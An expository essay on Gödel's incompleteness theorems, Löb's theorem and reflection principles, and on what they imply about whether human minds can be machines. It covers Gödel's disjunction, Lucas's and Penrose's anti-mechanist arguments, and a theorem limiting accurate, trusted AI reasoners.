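# Gödel's and Löb's theorems and human minds: can people trust their own mathematical reasoning?

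## Formal systems, provability, and the theorems of Gödel and Löb

Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem concern what a system of axioms can prove about itself. Kurt Gödel, an Austrian logician, published his two theorems in 1931, and the German mathematician Martin Löb published his in 1955. Together they raise a puzzle about the trust mathematicians routinely place in their axioms. Most mathematicians accept Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Anyone who accepts PA will also accept that it is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it. They can reason that the axioms are true, that deduction leads from truths only to truths, and that a contradiction is not true. But Gödel showed that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove its own consistency. Löb showed more generally that PA proves "if this statement is provable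 in PA, then it is true" only for statements that PA already proves.

So mathematicians appear to hold a belief about their axioms that does not follow from them. Some philosophers conclude that a human mind cannot be a machine. Others suspect that people face the same limit as formal systems, and that their confidence is based on something other than proof. Judging either view requires stating the theorems with their exact hypotheses, because much of the dispute is about which hypotheses people satisfy.

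### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system has a precisely specified language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. It is formal because a mechanical procedure can tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows by a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so the same procedure can check proofs. For any such system F, "F proves P", written F ⊢ P, means only that F has a proof ending in P.

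Since a program can check proofs, a program can also list theorems. It goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, tests whether each is a proof in F, and prints the last line of each proof it finds. It eventually prints every theorem of F.

The reverse also holds. Suppose a program prints sentences one after another, in any order. The logician William Craig showed how to turn this list into axioms that a machine can recognise, by replacing the nth sentence with n copies of itself joined by "and". To test whether a sentence is one of these axioms, the machine counts the copies, runs the program until its nth output, and compares that output with the repeated sentence. The new axioms have exactly the same consequences as the original list. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked this trick and the main theorems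 described below in the proof-checking program Lean. They used the trick to extend Gödel's first theorem to every consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

A "program" can be defined exactly as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Gödel and Alonzo Church gave other definitions of computability at about the same time, and all of them proved equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these definitions capture whatever anyone could compute by following a fixed method. Gödel had originally proved his result for a variant of the system in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* and for certain extensions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a fully general theorem required a mathematical definition of "mechanical procedure". Under that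 definition, a machine that prints arithmetical statements is much the same as a formal system of arithmetic, so a theorem about axioms can bear on whether the mind is a machine.

A program can list all the theorems of PA, but no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether PA proves it. If a sentence has not appeared in the list after a million years, it may still appear later, or it may never appear.

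PA consists of a few basic facts about adding one, addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily recognise them. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is far stronger and suffices for all ordinary mathematics. The theorems of Gödel and Löb apply to both PA and ZFC, but not to every formal system. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, for instance, proves or refutes every sentence in its language. Gödel's first theorem doesn't require induction, and the usual proofs of the second need only a restricted form of it. From here on, F always contains at least the basic facts and this restricted form of induction.

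### Statements as numbers

The language of PA has symbols for numbers but none for sentences or proofs. Gödel got around this by assigning each symbol a number and using a little number theory to pack a sequence of numbers into a single one, so that every sentence and every proof has a code number. The idea is less startling now than it was in 1931, since every computer stores text as numbers.

The coding turns facts about proofs into facts about numbers. "x codes a proof in F of the sentence with code y" is a relation between numbers that a machine can check, and F can prove each true case of it and refute each false one. □P is the arithmetical sentence stating that some number codes a proof of P in F. Con(F), the sentence expressing that F is consistent, is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is the falsehood 0 = 1. It states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. The box and the turnstile are easy to confuse.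 F ⊢ P is a fact about F, which someone might state in English, while □P is a sentence in F's own language that F may or may not prove.

Con(F) is a Π1 sentence (read "pi-one"), which means it states that every whole number has some mechanically checkable property. A single counterexample would refute such a sentence. Fermat's Last Theorem is also Π1, because anyone can check whether four given numbers satisfy its equation. The negation of a Π1 sentence is a Σ1 sentence ("sigma-one"), which states that some number has a mechanically checkable property. □P is Σ1, because it states that a proof of P exists.

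F proves every true Σ1 sentence, because some particular number makes the sentence true and F can carry out the check for that number. A true Π1 sentence has no such single case to check. Smith (2009) points out in *Back to Basics* that any Π1 sentence F fails to refute is true, since if it were false, F would prove its negation by checking a counterexample.

### The two incompleteness theorems

A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only true sentences. Soundness is the stronger property, since a system whose theorems are all true cannot prove 0 = 1. Gödel's first theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, requires only consistency: if F is consistent, there is a sentence of arithmetic that F neither proves nor refutes.

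The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself through its code number. Let A be any property that the language can express. A mechanical operation can take a formula with one blank and fill the blank with the formula's own code number. Let B be the formula "the result of performing this operation on formula number __ has property A". Performing the operation on B produces the sentence D, which is "the result of performing this operation on formula number b has property A", where b is B's code number. Since that result is D itself, F proves that D holds if and only if D's code number has property A. Such a sentence exists for every A, a result logicians call the diagonal lemma.

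Gödel took for A the property of not being provable in F. The lemma then supplies a sentence G, the Gödel sentence of F, with

F ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and F can verify this, so F proves □G. But F also proves ¬□G, because it proves both G and the equivalence of G with ¬□G, so F is inconsistent. Hence, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true, because G amounts to the statement that no number codes a proof of G.

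If F refuted G, it would prove □G, which is a false Σ1 sentence. A sound F therefore cannot refute G, though a consistent but unsound F can. Rosser constructed a slightly different sentence that F can neither prove nor refute as long as it is consistent.

We can infer that G is true if F is consistent and G is built in the standard way, so that □ expresses provability in F. People often leave out these conditions and say that G must be true because it asserts its own unprovability. Smith shows that this is careless, since an unsound system also has rigged sentences that satisfy the same equivalence and are false. Unprovability is also always relative to a particular formal system. Adding G to F as an axiom gives another system, which proves G in one line, so the theorem does not produce a truth that nobody could ever prove.

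The second theorem comes from looking again at the argument that G is unprovable. It had one premise, the consistency of F, and otherwise used only elementary facts about finite sequences of symbols. F is strong enough to contain that argument, so

F ⊢ Con(F) → G.

If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G. But a consistent F does not prove G, so a consistent F does not prove Con(F).

The line displayed above matters for the arguments about minds because it shows that F itself proves that if Con(F) holds, then so does G. F even proves that the two are equivalent. A person who concludes that G is true therefore adds only the belief that Con(F) holds, and Gödel's proof gives nobody any reason for that belief. This limits what follows from the common reading, which the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* puts well, that people can recognise some arithmetical statements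 as true although they do not follow from the axioms, and so no system of axioms fully captures people's understanding of arithmetic. It is easy to believe that PA is consistent. Given ten thousand pages of unfamiliar axioms, the same person may have no idea whether the system is consistent, and then has no idea whether its Gödel sentence is true.

The second theorem is also narrower than it sounds, because it rules out a proof of Con(F) only inside F. ZFC proves Con(PA), and Saitou and Noguchi proved the consistency of PA in Lean, whose logic goes beyond PA. The theorem also depends on how one writes "F is consistent". Smith works through an alternative that Gödel had in mind late in life, which counts a proof only if no proof with a smaller code number proves the negation of its conclusion. If F is consistent, this excludes no proofs, so the theorems stay the same. PA does prove that, in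 this new sense, F never proves both a sentence and its negation. But PA proves this for every F, including inconsistent ones, so the result is no evidence that F is consistent in the ordinary sense.

The second theorem also lets us build a system that is consistent but not sound. Let S be PA together with the false axiom ¬Con(PA). If S were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA), but the second theorem shows that PA cannot do this if it is consistent. So S is consistent if PA is. But S proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and there is no such number. For each particular number, S also proves that it does not code such a proof. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and cannot run through all the cases. The axioms of S hold in a nonstandard model, a structure that contains further "infinite" numbers after all the ordinary ones. In this model, one of the infinite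 numbers satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1 in PA.

S also proves a false statement about itself. Every proof in PA is also a proof in S, so S proves ¬Con(S), even though S is consistent. A consistent system can therefore have false theorems, but not false Π1 theorems. If F proved a false Π1 sentence, it would also prove the negation, by exhibiting the counterexample, and so be inconsistent.

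### Löb's theorem

The diagonal lemma also gives a sentence H for which F ⊢ H ↔ □H. This sentence is equivalent in F to its own provability, whereas Gödel's is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked whether F proves H. The answer is not obvious, because H could seemingly be either true and provable or false and unprovable without contradiction.

Löb's answer rests on three facts about □, now known as the derivability conditions. For all sentences P and Q:

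- **D1.** If F ⊢ P, then F ⊢ □P.
- **D2.** F ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- **D3.** F ⊢ □P → □□P.

D1 holds because a proof is a finite object that F can check. It applies only to theorems, so it does not mean that F proves P → □P for every P. D2 expresses the fact that joining a proof of "if P then Q" to a proof of P gives a proof of Q. D3 is D1 stated as a theorem of F, and it is the hardest to prove because the general reasoning behind D1 has to be carried out within F. PA and ZFC meet all three conditions. Arithmetic without any induction is too weak for the standard proofs of these conditions.

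Löb's theorem is this: if F ⊢ □P → P, then F ⊢ P.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same idea as Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese." If the sentence is true, then what it states holds, and since its condition is met, the moon is made of cheese. This reasoning establishes that if the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese, which is exactly what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, and the moon is made of cheese. Graham Priest, in an essay for the journal Inference (2021), shows that Löb's proof has the same structure, with "provable in F" in place of "true". This replacement normally blocks the paradox, because F cannot in general prove that □P implies P. Löb's theorem states that if F can prove this implication for a particular P, then F can also prove P.

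The full proof below is Smith's version. The sentence L comes from applying the diagonal lemma to the property "if provable in F, then P".

1. F ⊢ □P → P (the assumption)
2. F ⊢ L ↔ (□L → P) (the diagonal lemma)
3. F ⊢ L → (□L → P) (one half of line 2)
4. F ⊢ □(L → (□L → P)) (line 3 and D1)
5. F ⊢ □L → □(□L → P) (line 4 and D2)
6. F ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P) (line 5 and D2 again)
7. F ⊢ □L → □□L (D3)
8. F ⊢ □L → □P (lines 6 and 7)
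9. F ⊢ □L → P (line 8 and the assumption in line 1)
10. F ⊢ L (line 9 and the other half of line 2)
11. F ⊢ □L (line 10 and D1)
12. F ⊢ P (lines 9 and 11)

The assumption does its work only at line 9. Everything before that is available for any P whatever, true or false.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. Since F ⊢ □H → H, F proves H. The second incompleteness theorem also follows directly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out. When P is ⊥, the assumption becomes F ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥, and □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(F). So if F proves Con(F), F proves ⊥.

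Most people are surprised by how much Löb's theorem shows F cannot prove, beyond Con(F). If F is sound, then □P → P is true for every P, but F proves it only when F also proves P, and then the conditional adds nothing. This holds even when P is a modest conjecture that nobody has settled. Nonstandard models help to explain why. The sentence □P states that some number codes a proof of P, and the axioms of F do not exclude infinite numbers. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, points out that in such a model the "proof" may have infinitely many steps. Such a proof does not guarantee that P holds. Someone who reads □P → P has ordinary finite proofs in mind, but no axioms of this kind can restrict □P to those proofs.

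Priest finds the standard reaction too complacent. To prove something is to establish it, so "whatever is provable is true" seems to hold by the meaning of the word, and one would expect a good axiom system for arithmetic to prove it. In Inference, Priest points to systems that contain every truth of arithmetic and prove □P → P for every P. They also contain contradictions, which a non-standard logic keeps from making every statement provable, and they give up modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". That is a serious loss, since almost every mathematical argument uses the step. Anyone who reasons in the ordinary way is still subject to Löb's theorem.

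The twelve-line proof involves numbers only through the diagonal lemma and the three conditions. It therefore works for any notion that satisfies them, which is why philosophers have been able to ask whether it applies to belief.

### Reflection principles

Accepting F seems to involve accepting that F is sound, meaning that everything F proves is true. Soundness is harder to express in the language of arithmetic than Con(F), because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out the codes of exactly the true arithmetical sentences. If one did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, which is the liar paradox. Since the set of true statements, Tr, is not definable in arithmetic, logicians express soundness with an infinite list of sentences called a reflection principle.

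The *local* reflection principle for F consists of all sentences of the form

□P → P,

one for each sentence P. The *uniform* reflection principle does the same for formulas with a blank in them. For each formula P(x) it contains the sentence

for every number n, if F proves P(n), then P(n).

The uniform version is stronger because it covers infinitely many cases in one sentence. Let P(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in F". F proves that every instance of P(n) is provable in F, by considering two cases. If n codes no such proof, F can verify that by checking. If n does code one, F is inconsistent and proves everything, including P(n). Yet F does not prove "for every n, P(n)", since that is Con(F). Uniform reflection allows the step from "each case is provable" to "every case holds", which here yields Con(F). If a truth predicate with its own axioms is added to the language, a single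 sentence can express that everything F proves is true.

No consistent F proves even its own local reflection principle. This follows from Löb's theorem, because if F proved □P → P for every P, it would prove every P, including 0 = 1. A shorter proof uses the Gödel sentence G. If F proves □G → G, then, since F also proves ¬□G → G by the construction of G, it proves G and is inconsistent. Because G is a Π1 sentence, F cannot prove even the restriction of its reflection principle to Π1 sentences. Smith notes that adding this restricted principle to F gives exactly the same theorems as adding Con(F).

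A mathematician can add the full principle to F from outside. Let F′ be F with □P → P as a new axiom for every P, where □ still means provability in F. If F is sound, each new axiom is true. If F proves P, then P is true, and if F does not prove P, then □P is false and the implication holds trivially. Deduction from true axioms gives only truths, so F′ is also sound, and therefore consistent. It is strictly stronger than F because it proves Con(F) and G. But it proves neither Con(F′) nor its own reflection principle, in which □ would mean provability in F′. A mathematician who trusts F′ can add that principle too and repeat the step.

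Putting the whole series into one system from the start would be a mistake. We can use the diagonal method to write down a system whose axioms include □P → P for every P, where □ means provability in that same system, but by Löb's theorem that system proves every statement.

The step from F to F′ is safe because F is sound. Consistency alone would not be enough. For example, S, which is PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA), is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, that is, □⊥ with the box referring to S. Its reflection principle contains the sentence □⊥ → ⊥, so adding that sentence to S lets us derive 0 = 1 in a single step.

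## What Gödel's theorems imply about minds: Gödel's disjunction

A mathematician who trusts F can add its reflection principle and prove sentences that F does not prove. Gödel examined whether it follows that no formal system, and so no machine, could match the mathematician. He did this in the Gibbs Lecture, which he gave at Brown University on 26 December 1951 and never published himself. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg points out that Gödel had already claimed in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. In 1951 he thought he could prove only a weaker claim, that either the human mind surpasses every machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could settle.

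### From incompleteness to the disjunction

The argument compares three sets of arithmetical sentences. F is the set that a given formal system proves, and Tr is the set of true sentences. K is the set that an idealised mind could prove, meaning a human mathematician who has unlimited time and memory and makes no mistakes. Any proof such a mathematician could find counts, whatever axioms it uses, so logicians call the sentences in K absolutely provable. A sentence is absolutely undecidable if neither it nor its negation is in K.

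The usual assumption is that K ⊆ Tr, meaning that the idealised mind proves only truths. F is sound when F ⊆ Tr. Mechanism is the thesis that K = F for some formal system F, or equivalently that some Turing machine prints exactly the sentences in K. Koellner (2018) uses these three sets in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* to reconstruct the lecture as a series of three claims.

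Gödel began with formal systems and truth:

if F ⊆ Tr, then F ≠ Tr.

By the second incompleteness theorem, a sound F cannot prove Con(F), although Con(F) is true. This claim does not involve K, and Gödel warned against reading it as a result about what people can prove. He distinguished "objective" mathematics (Tr) from "subjective" mathematics (K). So far the argument shows only that no sound F proves all of objective mathematics.

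People do seem able to prove what F misses. Second-order arithmetic, which adds axioms about sets of numbers to PA, proves Con(PA). Third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets, proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the ladder continues up into set theory. If K includes everything that each of these systems proves, then K is larger than every one of them. But this tells us nothing about formal systems that are not on the ladder, including any that nobody has recognised as sound. Gödel therefore attached a condition to his second claim:

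if the idealised mind can prove that F is sound, then F ≠ K.

If the idealised mind can prove that F is sound, it can also prove Con(F). Because the idealised mind proves only truths, F really is sound, so F does not prove Con(F). Con(F) is therefore in K but not in F. Gödel put the point in terms of a person, who cannot consistently say of a particular system both "I perceive with certainty that its axioms and rules are correct" and "it contains all of mathematics".

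The third claim is the disjunction that either K ≠ F for every formal system F, or some true sentence is absolutely undecidable. To derive it, suppose the first alternative fails, so that K = F* for some system F*. Since K ⊆ Tr, F* is sound. By the first claim, Con(F*) is then true but not in F*, and so not in K. Its negation is false, so it is not in K either. Con(F*) is therefore absolutely undecidable. It is also a Π1 sentence, so the unanswerable question would be simple to state, namely whether a certain mechanical search through the whole numbers ever finds anything.

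Both alternatives can be true. Imagine K consisted of everything that follows from PA and all the true Π1 sentences. No program can list the true Π1 sentences, so no F would match K. This K is definable in arithmetic but Tr is not, so K would also miss some truths.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, observes that its proof uses almost nothing about minds. No F equals Tr, so no set of sentences can equal both Tr and some F. Taking that set to be K gives Gödel's disjunction, and taking it to be the set of sentences that machines can demonstrate gives an equally valid disjunction about machines. The mathematics is trivial once K is a definite set of true sentences, so any serious doubt about the disjunction must be about whether K is such a set.

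### A rule that nobody could verify

Nothing so far rules out K = F*, and Gödel accepted this in the lecture. He said that a finite rule might produce every axiom that people find evident, but that people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. If they could, they could prove Con(F*), which would then be in K but not in F*. The idealised mind could prove each theorem of F* separately, because those theorems are exactly the members of K, but it could not prove the general statement that all of them are true. The mind would then be a finite machine unable to understand its own functioning completely, and Gödel added that people would mistake this inability for inexhaustibility.

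Koellner quotes a later conversation in which Gödel distinguished two ways this could happen. We might not know the machine's exact specification, or we might know it without knowing that the machine works correctly. In both cases, "know" means know by mathematical proof. According to Avron, Gödel allowed that people might become certain from empirical evidence that the brain works like a computer.

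Gödel did not believe that F* exists. He was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that human reason can in principle settle every mathematical question, so that K = Tr. Part of his reason was that the sentences his theorems show to be undecidable in one system are decidable in a higher one, so they are not absolutely undecidable. This is weak evidence, because all the examples come from systems that mathematicians already accept as sound. Con(F*) would be different, since by hypothesis the idealised mind could not establish the soundness of F*.

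In a later note, Gödel argued against Turing that the mind "in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". But machines can develop too. Avron describes a robot that learns from teachers and from experience, so that its software and memory keep changing, and sees nothing in Gödel's theorems to stop it from acquiring the mathematical abilities that Gödel had in his twenties. Gödel also hoped that a solution to the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, would one day give a clear proof that the mind is not a machine, but he never claimed to have that proof. Ten years after the lecture, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed to prove the first alternative from the incompleteness theorems alone.

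Gödel thought that each alternative was "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". He argued that if the mind surpasses every finite machine, it cannot be the brain, which appears to be a finite machine made of neurons. He also argued that if there are absolutely undecidable truths, mathematics is not a human creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. These inferences are much less secure than the disjunction. The first assumes that a Turing machine can compute anything a brain can. Avron points out that this assumption goes well beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which concerns only fixed methods. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose accepts that human understanding is more than computation, but he does not conclude that the mind is something other than the physical brain.

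### A worked example: a machine that checks programs

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a version of the second claim for AI systems. They call a system accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may decline to answer. A group of people trusts the system if each of them assumes it is accurate, whether because of a proof, a good record in tests, or a mistake. A human-level reasoning system can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. Their theorem is that no system that is both accurate and trusted is a human-level reasoning system.

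Their main example is a system A that reads the code of a program and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". A well-behaved program is one that halts on every input. In the simplest case, A always gives an answer, and always the same answer for the same program. Consider the following program, Q, which can refer to its own code by the same kind of trick as the diagonal lemma:

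1. Run A on the code of Q.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A outputs "well-behaved", Q loops forever and A is wrong. So an accurate A does not output "well-behaved", and Q therefore halts. "Not well-behaved" would also be wrong, so A has to output "don't know". People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that Q halts, which solves a problem that A cannot solve.

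A second program, R, covers systems that answer at random or sometimes run forever. Its input is a program P and a supposed record T of a complete run of A on P. R checks whether T is a possible run of A ending in the verdict "well-behaved". If not, R stops. If so, and if P accepts inputs of this form, R runs P on (P, T) and outputs the result with "Not" in front. If A is accurate, R always halts, because it runs only programs that A has correctly classed as well-behaved. Suppose that A could output "well-behaved" for R, and let T be the record of that run. Given the input (R, T), R would run itself on the same input, which would run R again, without end, so the verdict would be false. An accurate A therefore never outputs "well-behaved" for R. Panigrahy and Sharan state this conclusion for every A, but an inaccurate A can output "well-behaved" for R and be wrong.

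They obtain similar results for planning and for finding paths through a graph. One of these results involves only finite problems. For any time limit, they construct a program that halts if A outputs "does not halt within the limit" and otherwise loops forever. When the program runs on its own code, an accurate A that takes slightly less time than the limit must output "don't know", because answering "does not halt within the limit" would make the program halt in time. If A runs for longer than the limit, it can correctly give that answer, because the program then halts only after the limit has passed. Someone who trusts A can give a short proof that the program does not halt within the limit, and the length of this proof does not grow with the limit.

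Accuracy is a strict requirement, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider calibrated systems. If such a system outputs "halts" with probability p above zero, the program it is given must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p, and the same condition applies to "does not halt". They construct a program that runs A on the program's own code many times and uses a statistical test to estimate whether p is above or below one half. The program loops forever if the test puts p above one half and halts if the test puts it below.

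When p is above one half, the program halts at most 1% of the time, but calibration requires more than 25%. When p is between zero and one half, the program halts at least 99% of the time, but calibration requires less than 75%. When p is exactly one half, the test usually never finishes, so the program halts at most 10% of the time, which is also too rarely. So p must be zero, which means a calibrated system never outputs "halts" for this program, although the program halts at least 99% of the time. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system must always abstain, but their proof excludes only the answer "halts". By their definition, a calibrated system could still output "does not halt" a fifth of the time.

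What the theorem shows about people depends on where they get the premise that A is accurate. For Q, nobody needs that premise, because anyone can run A on Q, see that it outputs "don't know", and infer that Q stops. Another machine could do the same. A fails because Q's behaviour depends on A's answer, and no insight into mathematics would help it.

R is a harder case, since no number of test runs shows that a program halts on every input. But the human has proved only that R always halts if A is accurate. A system that outputs proofs could prove this conditional too, because the argument takes only a few lines of elementary reasoning about programs. The conditional has the same form as Con(F) → G, which F itself proves. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* makes the same point against Lucas, who needs the further assumption that the mind can perceive that F is consistent. To conclude that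 R always halts, the human must assume that A is accurate, and a second machine with "A is accurate" among its axioms could reach the same conclusion.

The assumption can also be false. For example, a system might output "well-behaved" for every program. People who trust it can follow the proof about Q without a logical error and conclude that Q halts, but Q loops forever.

This creates a difficulty for the phrase "provably correct solution" in the definition of human-level reasoning. If people may assume that A is accurate because they trust it, they can "prove" falsehoods. Without that assumption, they have proved only the conditional, which A may be able to prove as well. The difficulty disappears if someone has proved that A is accurate, in which case the theorem is an instance of Gödel's second claim. A million successful tests would not prove this, because A might still be wrong about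 the next program. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans outperform every possible AI system. They note that engineers could extend A to handle the troublesome program, but there would then be a new program that the extended system could not handle.

### How definite is the idealised mind?

Some idealisation is unavoidable. All the mathematicians who have ever lived have proved only finitely many theorems, and a program can print any finite list, so mechanism would be trivially true of their actual output. Mathematicians also publish mistakes, so the assumption that K ⊆ Tr would fail if K included everything they published.

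Gödel's argument needs an extreme idealisation of the mind, though. Koellner gives a standard set of principles for K, under which it contains every logically valid sentence and everything that follows from its members. Most valid sentences have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe, so nobody could read them. The American logician Solomon Feferman pointed out that Gödel also supposed that the mind proves theorems only from evidently true axioms, by rules that evidently preserve truth (Fano and Graziani 2011). The soundness of K is therefore part of Gödel's description of the mind. Feferman did not accept Gödel's proof, and remarked that hardly any mathematician would regard "the human mind" as a mathematically clear concept.

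It is also unclear whose mind K describes. In conversation Gödel specified an individual mind with an unlimited lifespan, rather than the collective mind of the species. But individuals differ, as Avron stresses. Constructivists, unlike classical mathematicians, reject the general use of the law that every statement is either true or false. Some set theorists, but not all, find it evident that certain enormous infinite sets exist. This disagreement affects arithmetic too. Someone who can see that an axiom asserting the existence of such sets is true can also see that ZFC plus the axiom is consistent, which can be expressed as a Π1 sentence. A colleague who doubts the axiom may have no way to establish that sentence. More time and memory might not bring the two into agreement. Avron suspects that even an immortal Archimedes, working in isolation, might never have discovered Gödel's theorems.

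A person's abilities also change over time. Suppose you learn today, from new evidence about your brain, that the arithmetical truths you could have known last year were exactly the theorems of some system F. You can now infer Con(F), which you could not have known last year. This is not a contradiction, because your K has changed. Gödel's second claim applies only when F describes the same mind that trusts it.

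Even for one person at one time, what belongs to K depends on the standard of proof. Avron quotes Koellner's observation that justification in mathematics comes in degrees. David Hilbert thought that only finitistic methods, which avoid all reference to infinite objects, give absolute certainty. Avron also accepts a part of mathematics that treats infinity as potential, as most mathematicians did until the nineteenth century. ZFC assumes much more, and axioms beyond ZFC assume more still. Avron is as confident that ZFC is consistent as that the sun will rise tomorrow, because a century of intensive use has turned up no contradiction, but does not claim to be able to demonstrate it. The sentence stating that ZFC is consistent therefore belongs to K if strong evidence is enough, but may not if K requires demonstration.

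Several contributors to *Gödel's Disjunction*, a 2016 collection of essays, doubt that anyone can fix such a standard without being arbitrary. Raatikainen's review of the collection reports Stewart Shapiro's view that there is probably no sharp and stable notion of what an idealised human could know. Timothy Williamson argues that once we start to idealise, we have no principled place to stop, and that every mathematical truth turns out to be provable in principle. If Williamson is right, K = Tr and the first alternative holds, but only because we have stretched the word "provable" so far, and not because we have discovered something about human beings. According to Satzer's (2017) review, Koellner ends his chapter by concluding that either the notions of absolute provability and idealised knowability are themselves defective, or there are serious limits on any argument for the superiority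 of the human mind.

Defenders of Gödel can reasonably reply that a Turing machine is an idealisation too, since no computer has unlimited memory or runs forever, and it seems fair to compare idealised machines with idealised people. They can also reply that a concept can be usable without a definition in simpler terms. Nobody has such a definition of truth, but Tarski's axioms for it are precise enough for proofs. Koellner treats K the same way for the sake of argument, and shows that the disjunction follows from explicit axioms. A research project listed in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, set out to build a better formal framework for provability in principle. A successful framework would answer part of the objection, but axioms for K do not by themselves establish that human beings determine a unique K.

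The disjunction can also be defended without supposing that K is unique. If a person, a time and a standard of proof are specified precisely enough to determine a set of true sentences, the derivation shows that either no formal system matches that set or some truths are undecidable by that standard. The disjunction is therefore true however K is made precise, but which alternative is true can depend on the standard chosen. If only proofs in PA count, K is PA, and Con(PA) is undecidable by that standard. If every mathematical truth counts as provable in principle, K is Tr, and no machine matches it. In both cases the choice of standard settles which alternative is true, without any evidence about minds.

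## Lucas's argument that no machine can be a model of the mind

Gödel's disjunction leaves open whether K = F for some formal system F. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) claimed that the incompleteness theorems alone rule this out, because for every machine there is a truth of arithmetic that a mind can produce and the machine cannot.

The idea predates Lucas. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, finds it in a 1941 paper by the logician Emil Post, who observed that once someone has built a machine, people can prove a theorem that it does not prove. Post concluded that this shows at most that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can do, not that people are not machines. In 1956 the philosopher Ernest Nagel and the mathematician James Newman popularized the idea in Scientific American, and later in a book.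 They wrote that the brain seems to follow rules "far more powerful than the structure of currently conceived artificial machines". By writing "currently conceived", they left room for a better machine. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam called this a plain misapplication of Gödel's theorem. Nagel and Newman answered that Putnam had simply assumed that a machine equivalent to the mind could construct every proof of its own consistency that anyone could conceive. Lucas later set out the whole argument without Nagel and Newman's caution.

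### The contest

The argument has four premises.

1. The arithmetical sentences that a machine can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. A machine that models a mind can do simple arithmetic, so F contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
3. A machine that models a mind is consistent.
4. The mind can see that G, the Gödel sentence of F, is true.

Given the first three premises, Gödel's theorem implies that the machine never produces G. By the fourth premise, the mind does produce G, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind. Nobody in the debate disputes the theorem. In *Satan stultified*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) granted that mathematics alone cannot yield a conclusion about minds and that the argument also needs philosophical premises.

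Lucas presents the argument as a game. The mechanist first names a machine and claims that it can do everything a certain mind can do. The mind works out the corresponding system F, constructs G and asserts it. The mechanist may alter the machine, for instance by giving it G as an axiom, but the altered machine has its own Gödel sentence, which the mind then asserts. The mechanist may even build in an operation that adds Gödel sentences endlessly. Since a finite rule generates all these additions, the result is still a formal system with a further Gödel sentence. How far anyone can carry such extensions into the infinite is a hard question, but Lucas thinks the mechanist has to answer it, because the mind only has to assert the next Gödel sentence.

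Turing had remarked in 1950 that a victory of this kind is over one machine, and that nobody can triumph over all machines at once. Lucas agrees but thinks it doesn't matter. The mind needs only, for each machine, some sentence that defeats it, just as every whole number has a greater one although none is greater than all the others. A single difference in output is enough to show that the mind and the machine are not the same, even though the machine may be far quicker at arithmetic. If the mind is a machine, it is a particular machine, and Lucas insists that the mechanist say which. Benacerraf replied that the mind might be a machine whose program nobody can identify, in which case mechanism would be true even though the mechanist couldn't say which machine the mind is.

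Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk from 1996, lists the differences between the two versions. Penrose starts from Turing's theorem about halting. If a program identifies some computations that never stop, and is never wrong, we can use its code to construct another computation that never stops but that the program doesn't identify. Penrose also compares the machine with the whole community of mathematicians, whereas Lucas compares it with one reasonably numerate person. Penrose argues that a correct argument that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully grasps it, so if mathematicians follow algorithms, these must all be equivalent to a single formal system. Avron thinks this is false and cites the debate about Lucas and Penrose as a counterexample, since almost every logician who has written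 about their proofs rejects them.

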